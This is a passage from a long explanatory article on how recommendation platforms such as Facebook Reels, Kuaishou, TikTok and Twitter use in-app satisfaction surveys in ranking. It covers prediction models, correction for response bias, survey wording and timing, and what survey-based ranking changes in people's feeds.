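This formula reduced unsatisfying engagement but didn't significantly increase satisfying engagement. A stricter version did both. It set the reward to zero whenever the predicted chance of satisfaction was below 0.75 and used the product otherwise. For the videos in the table, A's reward would drop to zero and B's would stay at 0.162.

In a live test that ran for over a month, the stricter version increased satisfied engagement by 0.23% and reduced unsatisfying engagement by 0.93%. Those figures rely on a second prediction model, which was built separately but could make some of the same errors. Actual survey answers are better evidence, and there five-star ratings rose by 0.48% while one- and two-star ratings fell by 1.89%. Viewers also dismissed 3.03% fewer items, although the survey model had not used dismissals. The gains are small,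 but they came from changing one of several candidate generators.

### Facebook Reels puts a small model on top of a large one

In January 2026, Meta described a model for Reels, Facebook's short videos, that predicts answers to the question "To what extent does this video match your interests?" The system works as follows:

1. Each day Facebook picks viewing sessions at random and shows the question, with answers from 1 to 5.
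2. It weights the answers to correct for who was sampled and who responded, and reduces each one to yes or no.
3. The main ranking model has already predicted how likely the viewer is to like the video, share it and so on. A small additional model takes those predictions as inputs, along with some new features of the viewer and the video, and learns to estimate the chance of a yes.
4. That estimate enters the value function, where a high score gives a video a modest boost and a low score moves it down.

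Facebook also uses the estimates earlier in the process, to rebuild its profile of each user's interests and to train the models that search for candidates.

A few thousand survey answers a day are too few to train a large model to predict what sort of person likes what sort of video, which takes billions of views. They are enough for the small added layer because it only has to learn how existing predictions relate to a yes. This automates what Facebook did by hand in 2018, when it surveyed people about which interactions were meaningful and set points for likes and comments. Facebook now asks about the video itself, so the model can learn to give little weight to a likely comment if viewers who comment tend to say the video doesn't interest them.

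Meta compares its model with an earlier rule of thumb for guessing people's interests:

| | Earlier rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all predictions that are right | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision: share of predicted matches that are right | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of real matches that it finds | 45.4% | 66.1% |

The trade site Social Media Today reported that Facebook's recommendations had gone from 48.3% alignment with people's interests to more than 70%, but those figures are the old precision and the new accuracy, two different measures. Precision rose by about 15 points and accuracy by 12. The lower figures also describe a rule for guessing interests, not the recommender people were using.

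We can learn more by combining the three measures, because together they determine what share of answers were a yes. Both columns give about 39%, which suggests that Meta tested both methods on similar data. Out of 1,000 answers, the results would look roughly like this:

| Out of 1,000 answers, 395 of them yes | Earlier rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted matches | 370 | 410 |
| Viewer agreed | 180 | 260 |
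| Matches missed | 215 | 135 |
| Right in total | 595 | 715 |

A rule that always predicted "no match" would have been right 605 times, slightly more often than the earlier rule. This shows that Meta's baseline was weak, but also that accuracy isn't a very good test here, because a rule that never predicts a match is useless for choosing videos. A fairer comparison for precision is picking videos at random, which would be right 39% of the time. The survey model's 63% is a real improvement, although more than a third of its predicted matches are still wrong.

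Meta's live test covered more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. These effects are several times as large as those Google and Kuaishou report. In its post, Meta doesn't say how long the test ran or what "total engagement" includes, so it's hard to know how much of the difference comes from the model.

The survey term also seems to be a fairly small part of the ranking. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a transparency page updated in June 2026, lists ten significant predictions, such as how long someone will watch a reel and whether they will like it, hide it or move on to the next one. None of the ten predicts a survey answer. Meta says the list is partial, so Facebook may still use the survey model, but the omission fits with the "modest boost" in the January post.

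### Kuaishou gives survey answers their own path

If platforms simply added survey answers to the main model's training data, the answers would have almost no influence, because views outnumber them by more than 10,000 to one. Weighting the answers heavily enough to matter could let a few noisy ones disrupt a model that updates continuously. Li and colleagues designed a system called EASQ to avoid both problems.

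EASQ starts with the existing ranking model, which learns from behavior, and adds a small set of parameters near the bottom of that model using LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves a large table of weights unchanged and learns a correction made from two thin tables. For a 1,000 by 1,000 table, a correction of rank 8 needs 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

Call the original model's output h and the correction a. EASQ sends both along two paths, and square brackets here mark a quantity that a path can use but can't change during training:

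behavior path: h + [a]

survey path: [h] + a

The behavior path predicts what viewers will do, and the survey path predicts which of two videos will get the better survey answer. Training on clicks and viewing time can't change what the correction has learned from surveys, and errors on the survey path can't make the original model worse. Google's system had this protection in only one direction, stopping its survey predictor from altering the shared part of the network.

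So far the survey answers have affected the ranking only through the correction. EASQ therefore adds a third training objective based on direct preference optimization, the method that trains chat models on pairs of replies. For each pair of videos with different survey answers, it pushes the main model to prefer the one with the better answer. The ordinary version of the method compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting point. That copy would soon be out of date in a recommender that never stops learning, so EASQ uses the survey path for comparison instead. The strength of the push on a pair is proportional to:

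1 / (1 + e^(β · (main gap − survey gap)))

Each gap is the logarithm of the ratio between that path's score for the better-rated video and its score for the other. The main model gets a larger update when it favors the better-rated video less than the survey path does. But Kuaishou sets β to 0.1, which makes this adjustment mild. The expression is 0.50 when the gaps are equal and only 0.57 when the survey path's ratio is 20 times the main model's. So EASQ seems to train the main model on the survey pairs almost directly, with the survey path only slightly changing how much each pair counts.

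Kuaishou ranks videos using only the behavior path's score, so the surveys' influence depends on how much weight the third objective gets in training. Ranking improved as the team increased that weight, but got worse past a certain point. Unlike Facebook, Kuaishou has no separate satisfaction term in its value function for engineers to adjust.

In tests on past data from two parts of the app, EASQ ranked a video with a favorable answer first 47.7% and 51.1% of the time, compared with 46.9% and 48.1% for the best competing method. Removing the LoRA correction hurt the results most, and removing the preference objective also made them worse.

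The live test lasted seven days and used 5.1% of the main traffic. Satisfied answers rose by 0.93% in one part of the app and 0.53% in the other, while dissatisfied answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%, respectively. Viewing time rose by about half a percent in both. A week is too short to establish that the gains in viewing and app time are a sign of lasting value to users, which is how Li and colleagues interpret them. YouTube's change to tabloid-style videos, for example, looked like a loss after three weeks and a gain after three months. Kuaishou's measure of seven-day retention rose by only about 0.04%.

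The paper's check on the survey is also weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues found that people who answered "satisfied" behaved more positively toward that video than they usually do, while people who answered "dissatisfied" behaved less positively. The paper cites this as evidence that the answers are valid. The result makes random tapping unlikely, but it can't show that the survey adds information beyond what behavior already provides. If the two agreed perfectly, Kuaishou wouldn't need the survey.

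### Would it help to ask many people about the same item?

YouTube, Facebook and Kuaishou spread their survey questions thinly over a vast number of items. A platform could instead ask many people about the same few items. Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals* reports that Pinterest, where people save and browse images, names in-app surveys as a source of ranking signals in a guide for other companies. An image platform of this kind might, for example, ask about the visual quality of 5,000 images and collect ten answers for each.

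Averaging gives a steadier measure of each image but removes differences between viewers. An image that half the respondents love and half dislike gets the same score as one that everybody finds mediocre. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of measure, which gives an item the same score for every viewer, a quality measure. Averaging also makes the task much easier, because the model has to produce only one number per image instead of one for every combination of image and person. It probably suits visual quality better than interest or satisfaction, which depend more on the viewer.

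The platform could then train a model on pairs of images to give the better-rated image in each pair the higher score. If it compared each image with 1,000 others, it would have 2.5 million pairs, but they would all come from the same 5,000 averages. If an image happened to get unusually generous respondents, the error would affect all 1,000 of its pairs.

Such mistakes would be common with ten answers per image. Suppose ratings of the same image have a standard deviation of one point on a five-point scale. The average of ten ratings then has a standard error of 0.32, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.45. If one image is truly better by 0.3 points, the averages will be in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

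Treating the pairs as independent would make the results look far too certain. If the real sample is 5,000 images, error margins calculated from 2.5 million pairs would be about 22 times too small. Testing on randomly chosen pairs is also misleading, because nearly every image in those pairs also appears in training, so the model can do well by remembering images. To test the model on images nobody has rated, an engineer has to set aside whole images along with all their pairs.

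Pairs are still a reasonable choice for training because they train the model on the order of the images, which is all that a ranking needs. But adding pairs can't replace asking about more images.

### What can a model learn about satisfaction from behavior?

Even if a survey prediction model works mostly from behavior, it can improve on behavior alone because the survey answers add information about what each behavior means. Suppose 40% of people who finish a celebrity rumor say they were satisfied, compared with 80% of those who finish a repair guide. About 400 answers for each type would estimate both shares to within five percentage points. The platform could then apply these estimates to every rumor and guide it has, including those it has never asked anyone about.

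The same behavior can also mean different things for different people. YouTube gives the example of someone who shares every video they watch, even the ones they rate one or two stars. Once the system learns this, it gives less weight to that person's shares.

In some settings, the same behavior can be a sign of either satisfaction or dissatisfaction. Search engines now often place an AI-written summary above the results. Spending a long time on one of the pages below normally suggests that the page was useful, but it may also mean that the summary didn't answer the question. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, tested how well different methods predict satisfaction with these summaries, using 6,589 searches that users had rated from one to five. Predictions from a simple rule based on reading time had a correlation of 0.29 with the users' ratings.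 The best standard machine learning models reached about 0.41, and a language model trained to interpret each action in context, using the search query and the text of the pages, reached 0.46.

Facebook's added layer must give two reels the same score if they have the same predicted likes, shares and viewing time, and the same values for every other feature. It can learn that repair guides are usually satisfying, but it can't score one guide lower for leaving out the last step unless its inputs reflect the omission.

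One platform at the 2024 workshop reported that its models' predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with survey answers, though some did better. At 0.2, the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers (0.2 squared). If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, the video with the higher prediction gets the better answer in about 56% of pairs. With a correlation of 0.46, it would do so in about 65%.

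The platform's explanation, if it had one, isn't public, but there are several likely reasons for such a low figure:

- **Single answers are noisy.** Suppose viewers' true chances of answering "satisfied" average 80% and mostly fall between 70% and 90%. Even a model that knew every one of those chances exactly would have a correlation of only 0.25 with the answers, because each answer is still a yes or a no.
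- **The worst videos are missing.** People can answer only about videos that the recommender chose for them, and on Kuaishou only after watching for several seconds or reaching the halfway point. Removing the clear failures leaves less variation to predict.
- **Ratings bunch at the top of the scale.** If almost everyone picks four or five, much of what remains may be differences in how people use the scale.
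- **The model predicts beforehand.** Wang and colleagues could use what people did during the search they were rating, which a recommender doesn't know when it orders a feed.

So a correlation of 0.2 doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad, and a weak prediction can still be useful across billions of views. But with a correlation that low, p(satisfied) is a poor guide to how a particular person will feel about a particular video, so a value function that gives it a large weight relies on a number that is often wrong.

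An overall correlation can also make a model look better at ranking than it is. Some people rate almost everything highly, and a model can raise its correlation by identifying them. This may partly explain why the viewer's history did so well in Google's tests without any information about the item. But a viewer's generosity adds the same amount to the predicted rating of every video in their feed, so it doesn't change the order. A more useful test for ranking would be how often the model correctly orders two videos rated by the same person.

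Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, made both comparisons on MovieLens, a site where people rate movies. In 2023 and 2024 the site asked members how they expected to rate movies they hadn't seen. Members ignored 98.8% of the three million prompts, but 551 of their guesses were followed by a real rating at least a day later. Those guesses correlated with the real ratings at 0.69, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for three recommenders that the team trained on up to 33 million ratings.

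The gap was smaller on the ordering test. When a member later rated two movies differently, the member's guesses had put them in the right order 72% of the time, compared with 64% to 67% for the trained recommenders, a difference that could be due to chance. The recommenders did at least as well as people on old movies with many ratings. The 551 guesses came from just 277 members, who had chosen to watch and rate those movies, so the results may not hold for videos that a feed plays automatically.

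Still, the guesses contained information that the site's data lacked. Adding them to all the automated predictions reduced the squared error by 26%. A member may have disliked the trailer, or heard about the movie from a friend with similar taste, and the ratings don't capture either. Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the guess about a movie with the member's earlier guesses about other movies, including similar ones, but this didn't help. Although members were guessing about movies they hadn't watched, the finding is discouraging for any method that extends a few answers to many items, because people reveal some of what they know about an item only when asked about that item.

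Several platforms at the workshop had found that the same prediction model worked better for some users than others, and that its performance also varied by subject, for example between cats and politics. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that platforms collect extra survey answers where the predictions are weakest. That would help with subjects the surveys have neglected, but less with people who never respond.

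## Who answers in-app surveys, and can the bias be corrected?

Response bias is the distortion that arises when the people who skip a survey would have answered differently from those who respond. When only 2% of people respond, the result depends heavily on how they differ from everyone else. If they are happier, the platform will overestimate satisfaction, and a survey prediction model trained on their answers may repeat the error in its score for every video.

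*Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) reported signs of response bias at Google. Google showed surveys uniformly to all users of a large recommender, asking each about one item they had recently consumed. Response rates were higher where satisfaction scores were higher, and the team concluded that people are more likely to respond when they are satisfied.

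But Google couldn't see how satisfied the users who didn't answer were, so this comparison must rest on group averages or estimates. The same pattern would appear if regular users were both happier and more willing to answer surveys, even if satisfaction itself had no effect on who answered. A platform can fairly easily correct for bias that comes from how regularly people use it, but not for bias that comes from satisfaction itself.

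### Giving rare answers more weight

The usual correction is inverse propensity weighting. The platform estimates each person's chance of answering (the propensity) and weights each answer by one divided by that chance. An answer from someone with a 1% chance stands for 100 people, and an answer from someone with a 3% chance stands for about 33.

Suppose a platform surveys 10,000 people, half of them heavy users and half light users:

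| | Heavy users | Light users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Actually satisfied | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Chance of answering | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Answers | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Favorable answers | 120 | 20 | 140 |
| Weight of each answer | 33.3 | 100 | |
| Favorable answers, weighted | 4,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |

Of the 200 answers, 70% are favorable, because heavy users supply three quarters of them. After weighting, 6,000 out of 10,000 are favorable, which matches the true 60%.

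Now suppose that satisfied people in each group answer three times as often as the rest, while the groups' overall response rates stay at 3% and 1%. About 138 of the 150 heavy users who answer will be satisfied, and 33 of the 50 light users. The raw share of favorable answers is now 86%, and weighting by group lowers it only to about 80%, which is still 20 points too high. Each group gives as many answers as before, so the platform has no reason to choose different weights.

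Weights therefore repair only the part of the bias that observed features explain. Yildiz, Safyan and Harper (2019), in *User Sentiment as a Success Metric*, set out the requirement, which statisticians call "missing at random," in two parts:

- Among people with the same observed features, whether someone answers is unrelated to what they would say.
- Everyone has some chance of answering.

The second example breaks the first condition. A platform can't test that condition with the survey alone, because it would need answers from the people who didn't give any. But it can calculate how much a violation would matter. If satisfied people are k times as likely to answer as otherwise similar dissatisfied people, and a share s of the answers is favorable, then:

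true share satisfied = s / (s + k · (1 − s))

If 80% of answers are favorable, the true share of users with a favorable view is 80% when they are as likely to answer as other users, 67% when they are twice as likely, and 57% when they are three times as likely.

This kind of error distorts a ranking less than an average. If k is 3 for every video, all the estimates are too high, but the videos stay in the same order. The gaps between the estimates also change, which affects a value function with several terms. In the first section's example, the celebrity rumor satisfied 40% of viewers and the bicycle repair guide 80%. With k at 3, a survey would put them at 67% and 92%. The guide would then rank above the rumor only if the weight on satisfaction exceeded 0.975, instead of 0.625. If k differs between videos, the order can be wrong too.

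### Google's network with two heads

Google has far more features to work with than heavy or light use, so it estimates the chance of answering with a neural network. The network turns information about the user, the item and the context, such as the time of day, into a shared set of numbers. Two smaller networks, or heads, use them. One learns from every survey shown and predicts whether the user will answer. The other learns from the answered surveys and predicts the rating. The two heads train together on the sum of two losses:

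satisfaction loss = sum over answered surveys of (error in predicted rating ÷ predicted chance of answering)

response loss = error in predicting who answers, over all surveys shown

With a 2% response rate, the response head could be right 98% of the time by predicting that nobody will answer. Google therefore trained it on equal numbers of answered and unanswered surveys, then rescaled its predictions to match the real response rate. The head learned faster this way and distinguished more accurately between people who would and wouldn't answer.

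Very small response probabilities produce very large weights. An answer from someone with a 0.1% chance of responding would count 1,000 times, as much as 20 answers from people with a 2% chance. If that person tapped the wrong star, the mistake would have a large effect on the model. Google clipped the weights to prevent this, using the 25th and 75th percentiles of the predicted response rate as limits. If those percentiles were 1% and 3%, for example, every weight would lie between 33 and 100, and that person's answer would count 100 times instead of 1,000. With clipped weights, though, the people least likely to answer remain underrepresented.

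Weighting the answers can help even though the satisfaction head already has a lot of information about each user. In the first example, a model that could tell heavy users from light ones would learn the correct 80% and 40% without weights. But a real model can't fit every kind of user equally well, and without weights it will fit the frequent responders best. Christakopoulou and colleagues' tests on past data are consistent with this, since weighting reduced the error for people unlikely to answer and didn't increase it for the others.

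They then ran an A/B test against the same kind of model without weights. Unsatisfying engagement fell significantly overall. It fell most in the groups with the lowest response rates, which started below 0.84%, and rose slightly in the top group, where 2.6% to 4.8% of surveys got an answer. We would expect roughly this tradeoff, since weighting makes frequent responders' answers count for less.

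The breakdown by response rate is weaker evidence than the overall result. Christakopoulou and colleagues assigned users to random buckets and then sorted the buckets by response rate. If each bucket contained only a few hundred surveys, chance could produce most of the differences in response rate, and the users in low-response buckets wouldn't be especially reluctant to answer.

### TikTok corrects both the model and the metric

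TikTok applies the same idea to its surveys about unwanted content. One of them asks whether a video is suitable for the platform. A viewer who answers "no" or "only for 18+" then picks a reason, for example that the video is sexually suggestive, violent or spam. *USM* starts from the chance that a survey comes back with a particular answer, such as "like":

P(like | survey shown) = P(like | answered) × P(answered | survey shown)

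A survey-submit model estimates the last factor. Its inputs include demographic information and the video's engagement counts, and one of the most important is the number of surveys the user has answered before. TikTok gives each answer a weight of 1 / P(answered | survey shown) when it trains the model that predicts answers. It also uses these weights to correct its measure of how common a problem is:

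corrected rate = (sum of weights of answers reporting the problem) ÷ (sum of weights of all answers)

For the 10,000 people in the table, the same formula with favorable answers on top gives 6,000 ÷ 10,000, or 60%.

In A/B tests, the weighted model reduced the rate of survey answers reporting sexual content by 1.44% and the rate reporting inappropriate content by 3.53%. Sexual content fell by 3.9% by the corrected measure. TikTok treats this larger drop as evidence that the method works, but training and the corrected measure used the same estimated response rates, so an error in them would affect both.

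Reports and dislikes are better evidence because they don't depend on the weights. They fell by 1.75% and 2.57%, respectively, after TikTok launched its survey model. But the comparison was with a system that had no survey model, so much of the improvement may have come from using surveys at all rather than from the weights.

TikTok's other tests suggest that weighting adds less once the model makes better use of its features. The team measured how often the model scores a randomly chosen "I don't like it" answer above a randomly chosen other answer, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

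| Model | Score on the satisfaction survey |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.742 |
| Baseline with weights | 0.766 |
| Network that makes more use of language, region and device | 0.772 |
| That network with weights | 0.772 |

The weights still slightly improved how well the model orders videos for a single user, raising the test score from 0.712 to 0.717. TikTok based that test on likes, shares and favorites because few users answer enough surveys to allow comparisons among their own answers.

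Viewers who are unlikely to answer remain hard to predict. For the quarter with the lowest estimated chance of answering, the unweighted model predicted 74% fewer complaints about sexual content than these viewers made, and the weighted model predicted 46% fewer. These figures are noisy because this quarter supplies few answers. They also come only from people who answered, as do Google's tests on past data, so neither company has checked its predictions against the opinions of people who did not answer.

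### Random assignment doesn't remove the bias

An A/B test can still be biased, even though both groups contain the same mix of people, because the change under test can affect who answers. Yildiz and colleagues, also at Google, simulated a product change that had no effect on satisfaction but raised the response rate from 9% to 15%, mostly by attracting answers from happier users. A simple comparison of the answers showed a false improvement of seven percentage points.

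Inverse weighting removed surprisingly little of the bias. Its average error was 5.7 points with the exact features that determined who answered and 5.9 points with distorted versions of them. Predicting everyone's answer from the respondents' answers had almost no bias with the exact features, but a typical single run was still off by about six points. With the distorted features, the average error rose to three points and the typical single-run error to ten.

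The simulations also show why clipping extreme weights is attractive. When Yildiz and colleagues used the distorted features to estimate the effect only for people who had answered, inverse weighting was typically off by about three points, but a few extreme weights raised its average error to 33 points. The experiments were small, with about 5,000 people in each group. A large platform would get steadier estimates, but more data wouldn't remove the bias from missing features.

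### Recent attempts to do better

Platforms still rely on weighting to correct survey bias. Facebook weights its Reels survey answers, but Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) lists reducing bias in "survey sampling and delivery" as future work. In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), another team at Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, weighted respondents to resemble the target population in age, region, activity and time on the platform. They also trimmed extreme propensities. After weighting, the two groups differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation on every feature. This is a useful check that the weights balanced those features, but respondents could still differ from the target population in how much they liked the videos.

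*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026), a paper from November, combines weighting with a prediction for everyone:

estimate = average prediction for everyone + weighted average of (answer − prediction) among those who answered

Suppose a model predicts that 75% of heavy users and 50% of light users are satisfied, an average of 62.5%. In the first example, the answers show that the prediction is five points too low for heavy users and ten points too high for light users. The average correction is −2.5 points, which gives the true 60%. When the predictions are good, the errors vary less than the answers do, so the estimate is more precise than one from the survey alone. But the correction still comes from the people who answered, so the method also gives about 80% in the second example, where satisfied people answer three times as often.

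Customers who don't answer a support survey still leave a transcript, which researchers can use to estimate their satisfaction. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (Hong and Potteiger, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to do this for 8,880 support conversations at a consumer goods company. Customers had rated only 6% of the conversations. Satisfaction averaged 3.62 out of five in the rated conversations and 2.91 across all of them.

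That gap is consistent with Google's finding, but its size is uncertain. The model's scores correlated with customers' actual ratings at only about 0.65. A satisfied customer who leaves without saying thanks may also look less satisfied in a transcript than they were. Hong and Potteiger work for Dimension Labs, whose platform produced the scores, so they have an interest in concluding that surveys miss a lot.

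A platform could also try to get more people to answer. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports that researchers who run a news recommender are looking into incentives for completing surveys. Incentives may bring in people who would otherwise not answer, but some of them may tap any answer to get the reward.

### When the survey appears

Some opinions are missing because the platform never asks for them. Kuaishou waits until someone has watched seven seconds or half of a video before asking about it. This gives people time to form a judgment, as Li and colleagues intend, but it also raises the average survey score, because people leave many of the failed recommendations before the survey appears.

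Suppose 100 people get a video and 40 of them swipe away before the survey can appear. Of the 60 who stay, 48 are satisfied, so the survey would show 80% satisfaction even if all 60 answered. If only four of the 40 who left would have said they were satisfied, the true figure is 52%. Weighting can't recover the missing answers, because each weight is one divided by the person's chance of answering, and that chance was zero for everyone who left.

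A model trained on such answers estimates how satisfied people will be if they stay. The platform can still use that estimate by multiplying it by the chance that the viewer stays, which would lower the 80% in this example to 48%. This treats everyone who leaves early as dissatisfied, so the result is slightly too low here, but it is closer to 52% than the survey result was.

Bakhshi and colleagues showed surveys at random after recommended videos, whether people had watched, engaged with or skipped them. A playable thumbnail above the question reminded people what they were rating. This method includes the failed recommendations that Kuaishou's rule leaves out, although people who skipped a video may be rating little more than its first second.

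### What the platform asks

Bakhshi and colleagues also compared three questions, each with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers from 18 countries:

- How likely are you to return to the platform to view more posts like this?
- To what extent does this video match your interests?
- Was this video worth your time?

Within each type of content, people's average answers about returning had a correlation of 0.63 with their answers about time well spent and 0.58 with those about interests, so the questions overlap but aren't interchangeable. For learning and do-it-yourself videos, willingness to return was more closely related to whether the video was worth the time, while for celebrity and fashion videos it was more closely related to interest.

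Only one of the three questions, whether the person would return, noticeably improved predictions of who would come back the next day. It raised accuracy from 78% to 83%, while the other two left it at about 78%. It is therefore a better question for predicting retention, but that doesn't make it a better measure of satisfaction. People who return out of habit may say they will come back, whatever they thought of the video.

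Several participants in the platform workshop had also found that asking whether a post makes you angry gets significantly different answers from asking whether it would make people angry. Survey researchers often use the indirect version because people may be reluctant to admit some of their own feelings. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation.

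Wording also contributes to answers bunching at four and five. Participants said that "worth your time" is a low bar, so in practice the question doesn't separate videos that are somewhat worth the time from those that are very much worth it. Suppose video A gets 50% fives and 45% fours, while video B gets 90% fives and 5% fours. If the platform counts four and above as satisfied, both score 95%. If it counts only fives, B leads by 40 points. A higher cutoff helps only if people use the top of the scale in similar ways.

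Bakhshi and colleagues dropped neutral answers from their training data because including them made the model worse at telling positive answers from negative ones. Kuaishou gives viewers an "uncertain" option so they don't have to guess. Both choices produce cleaner labels, but a model trained without neutral answers may be overconfident about videos that people neither like nor dislike.

A person may answer the same question differently on another day. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) cites earlier work in which people rated the same films inconsistently at different times. The ranking of two very good models may therefore reverse when the same people rate the same films again. Unlike response bias, this noise mostly averages out over many answers, as long as people's moods don't all shift in the same direction.

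### Ratings that users volunteer

People who volunteer ratings also choose which items to rate. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, measured the effect of this choice on LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service. In 2006 they gave listeners 30-second clips of ten songs, picked at random from a set of 1,000, and asked them to rate each song. They then compared these ratings with those that 5,400 of the same listeners had already given to songs they chose themselves.

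Fours and fives were many times rarer among the random songs. About 1,700 ratings were for songs the same listener had rated before, and the two ratings agreed well. This suggests that the difference came mainly from which songs people had rated, not from a change in how they used the scale. It also suggests that ratings can be fairly stable, at least for songs people know well enough to have rated already.

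Part of the difference arose before listeners rated any songs, because LaunchCast let them steer their stations toward music they liked. But their choice of which songs to rate also mattered. About 65% of listeners said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. The share who said they rated songs "very often" was 94% for songs they loved, 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. These ratings therefore overrepresent strong opinions in both directions, whereas Google's surveys drew more answers where satisfaction was higher. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* warns against comparing scores collected in different ways, because each method has its own bias.

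Selection can also hide a model's mistakes. A recommender trained on songs that people chose to rate, and tested on more of the same, can do well while badly overestimating how much people like other songs. Marlin and colleagues found the problem only because they could test against ratings of randomly chosen songs. When they explicitly modeled why ratings were missing, predictions for those songs improved significantly.

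In 2017 Netflix replaced its five stars with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down to get more ratings by making them easier to give. In a test with hundreds of thousands of users, thumbs had drawn 200% more ratings than stars (Samuelson, 2017, *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down*). An easier button probably attracts some people with milder opinions, but the figure doesn't show who gave the extra ratings. A thumbs-up also doesn't distinguish a film someone loved from one they merely liked, as stars could.

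Netflix also had doubts about what its star ratings meant. Its head of product, Todd Yellin, pointed to a big gap between how people rated programs and what they watched, according to Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* (2017). In his example, a viewer can honestly give five stars to a documentary about unrest but may still want a comedy most evenings.

Compulsory ratings remove the choice of what to rate, but they don't make ratings comparable between listeners. The music app Piki plays a clip in a loop until the listener chooses "dislike," "like" or "super-like." In *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems*, Shahout, Peisakhovsky and colleagues (2023) found that a rating depended more on who gave it than on the song. A listener's average rating of other songs predicted it more than twice as strongly as other people's average rating of the same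 song. Some listeners liked nearly everything, and because the app pays small amounts for ratings, some may have been tapping at random.

In 2021 Piki began unlocking the "dislike" button after three seconds, "like" after six and "super-like" after twelve. Listeners became pickier, fewer of them liked every song, and their ratings depended more on the song itself. In a follow-up experiment with over 1,000 users, Shahout and colleagues varied only the delay before "like," from three to nine seconds. With a longer delay, people gave fewer likes and more super-likes, apparently because someone who had already waited nine seconds didn't mind waiting another three. The delay changed what a like meant, so a recommender that treated likes from before and after the change as equivalent would infer shifts in taste that never happened.

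## Does ranking by survey answers change what people get?

Ranking by what people say they want changes what appears in a feed. In the studies so far, users have mostly seen less anger and more of what they ask for, though sometimes also fewer posts from political opponents. It is much harder to show that anyone feels better as a result. It is also hard to know how often companies have tried a survey signal and dropped it because it reduced usage.

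### What Twitter users wanted from their timelines

The most direct comparison is an audit of Twitter by Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked timeline, and the team also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. The extension covered the page while it worked, so participants didn't see the tweets in advance.

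Participants then judged all the tweets, mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they reported which emotions the author expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If they considered a tweet political, they also reported its ideological leaning, whether it was hostile to the author's political opponents, and how it changed their view of each side.

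The table gives the difference between Twitter's ranking and the newest-first timeline, in standard deviations:

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Political tweets in the ranked timeline were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and they left readers with a worse opinion of their political opponents. Readers felt slightly happier as well as angrier, so the ranking seems to have favored emotional tweets in general. Separate GPT-4 labels of the tweets' emotions and hostility gave similar results, which makes it less likely that readers were just misjudging authors they disliked.

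Participants only slightly preferred the tweets the ranking chose to the newest tweets, and for politics they slightly preferred the newest. They could answer yes (1), indifferent (0) or no (−1) when asked whether they wanted a tweet. If those answers had a standard deviation of 0.8, for example, the ranking would move about five answers in a hundred up one step, such as from no to indifferent. For political tweets, it would move about 14 in a hundred down one step. Yet Twitter's own long-running experiment found that people with the ranked timeline saw far more tweets.

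Replies may explain part of this. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 US users of X in autumn 2024. They asked users to rate how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, achievement and caring for others, and used a language model to detect the same values in posts. They measured the correlation between each person's order of values and the order in which the feed promoted them. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were the same, and −1 would mean they were reversed.

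Posts from accounts people had chosen to follow matched their values moderately well (0.30). The posts the algorithm promoted from among these conflicted slightly with their values (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication Republicans' figure was slightly positive.

Likes and reposts agreed with people's stated values, but replies agreed much less, and for Democrats they went slightly against those values. People often reply to a post because they object to it. But Twitter's published 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, and in X's August 2026 code the ratio was still ten. Epstein and colleagues had only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and they didn't test the mechanism experimentally, so it is still only a plausible explanation.

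#### Reordering the same tweets by what people said

Milli's team also used the survey answers to build a third timeline. They took the roughly twenty tweets each person had judged and kept the ten that person rated highest, breaking ties at random. This timeline had less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranking, and more happiness.

But the gains on partisanship and hostility came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, including their attacks on the reader's side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. Many people are apparently happy to read insults aimed at their opponents, even though people don't want to read ones aimed at their own side. Ranking by such answers could make a feed calmer and also more one-sided. The survey-ranked timeline and Twitter's had similar effects on how readers felt about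 the two sides.

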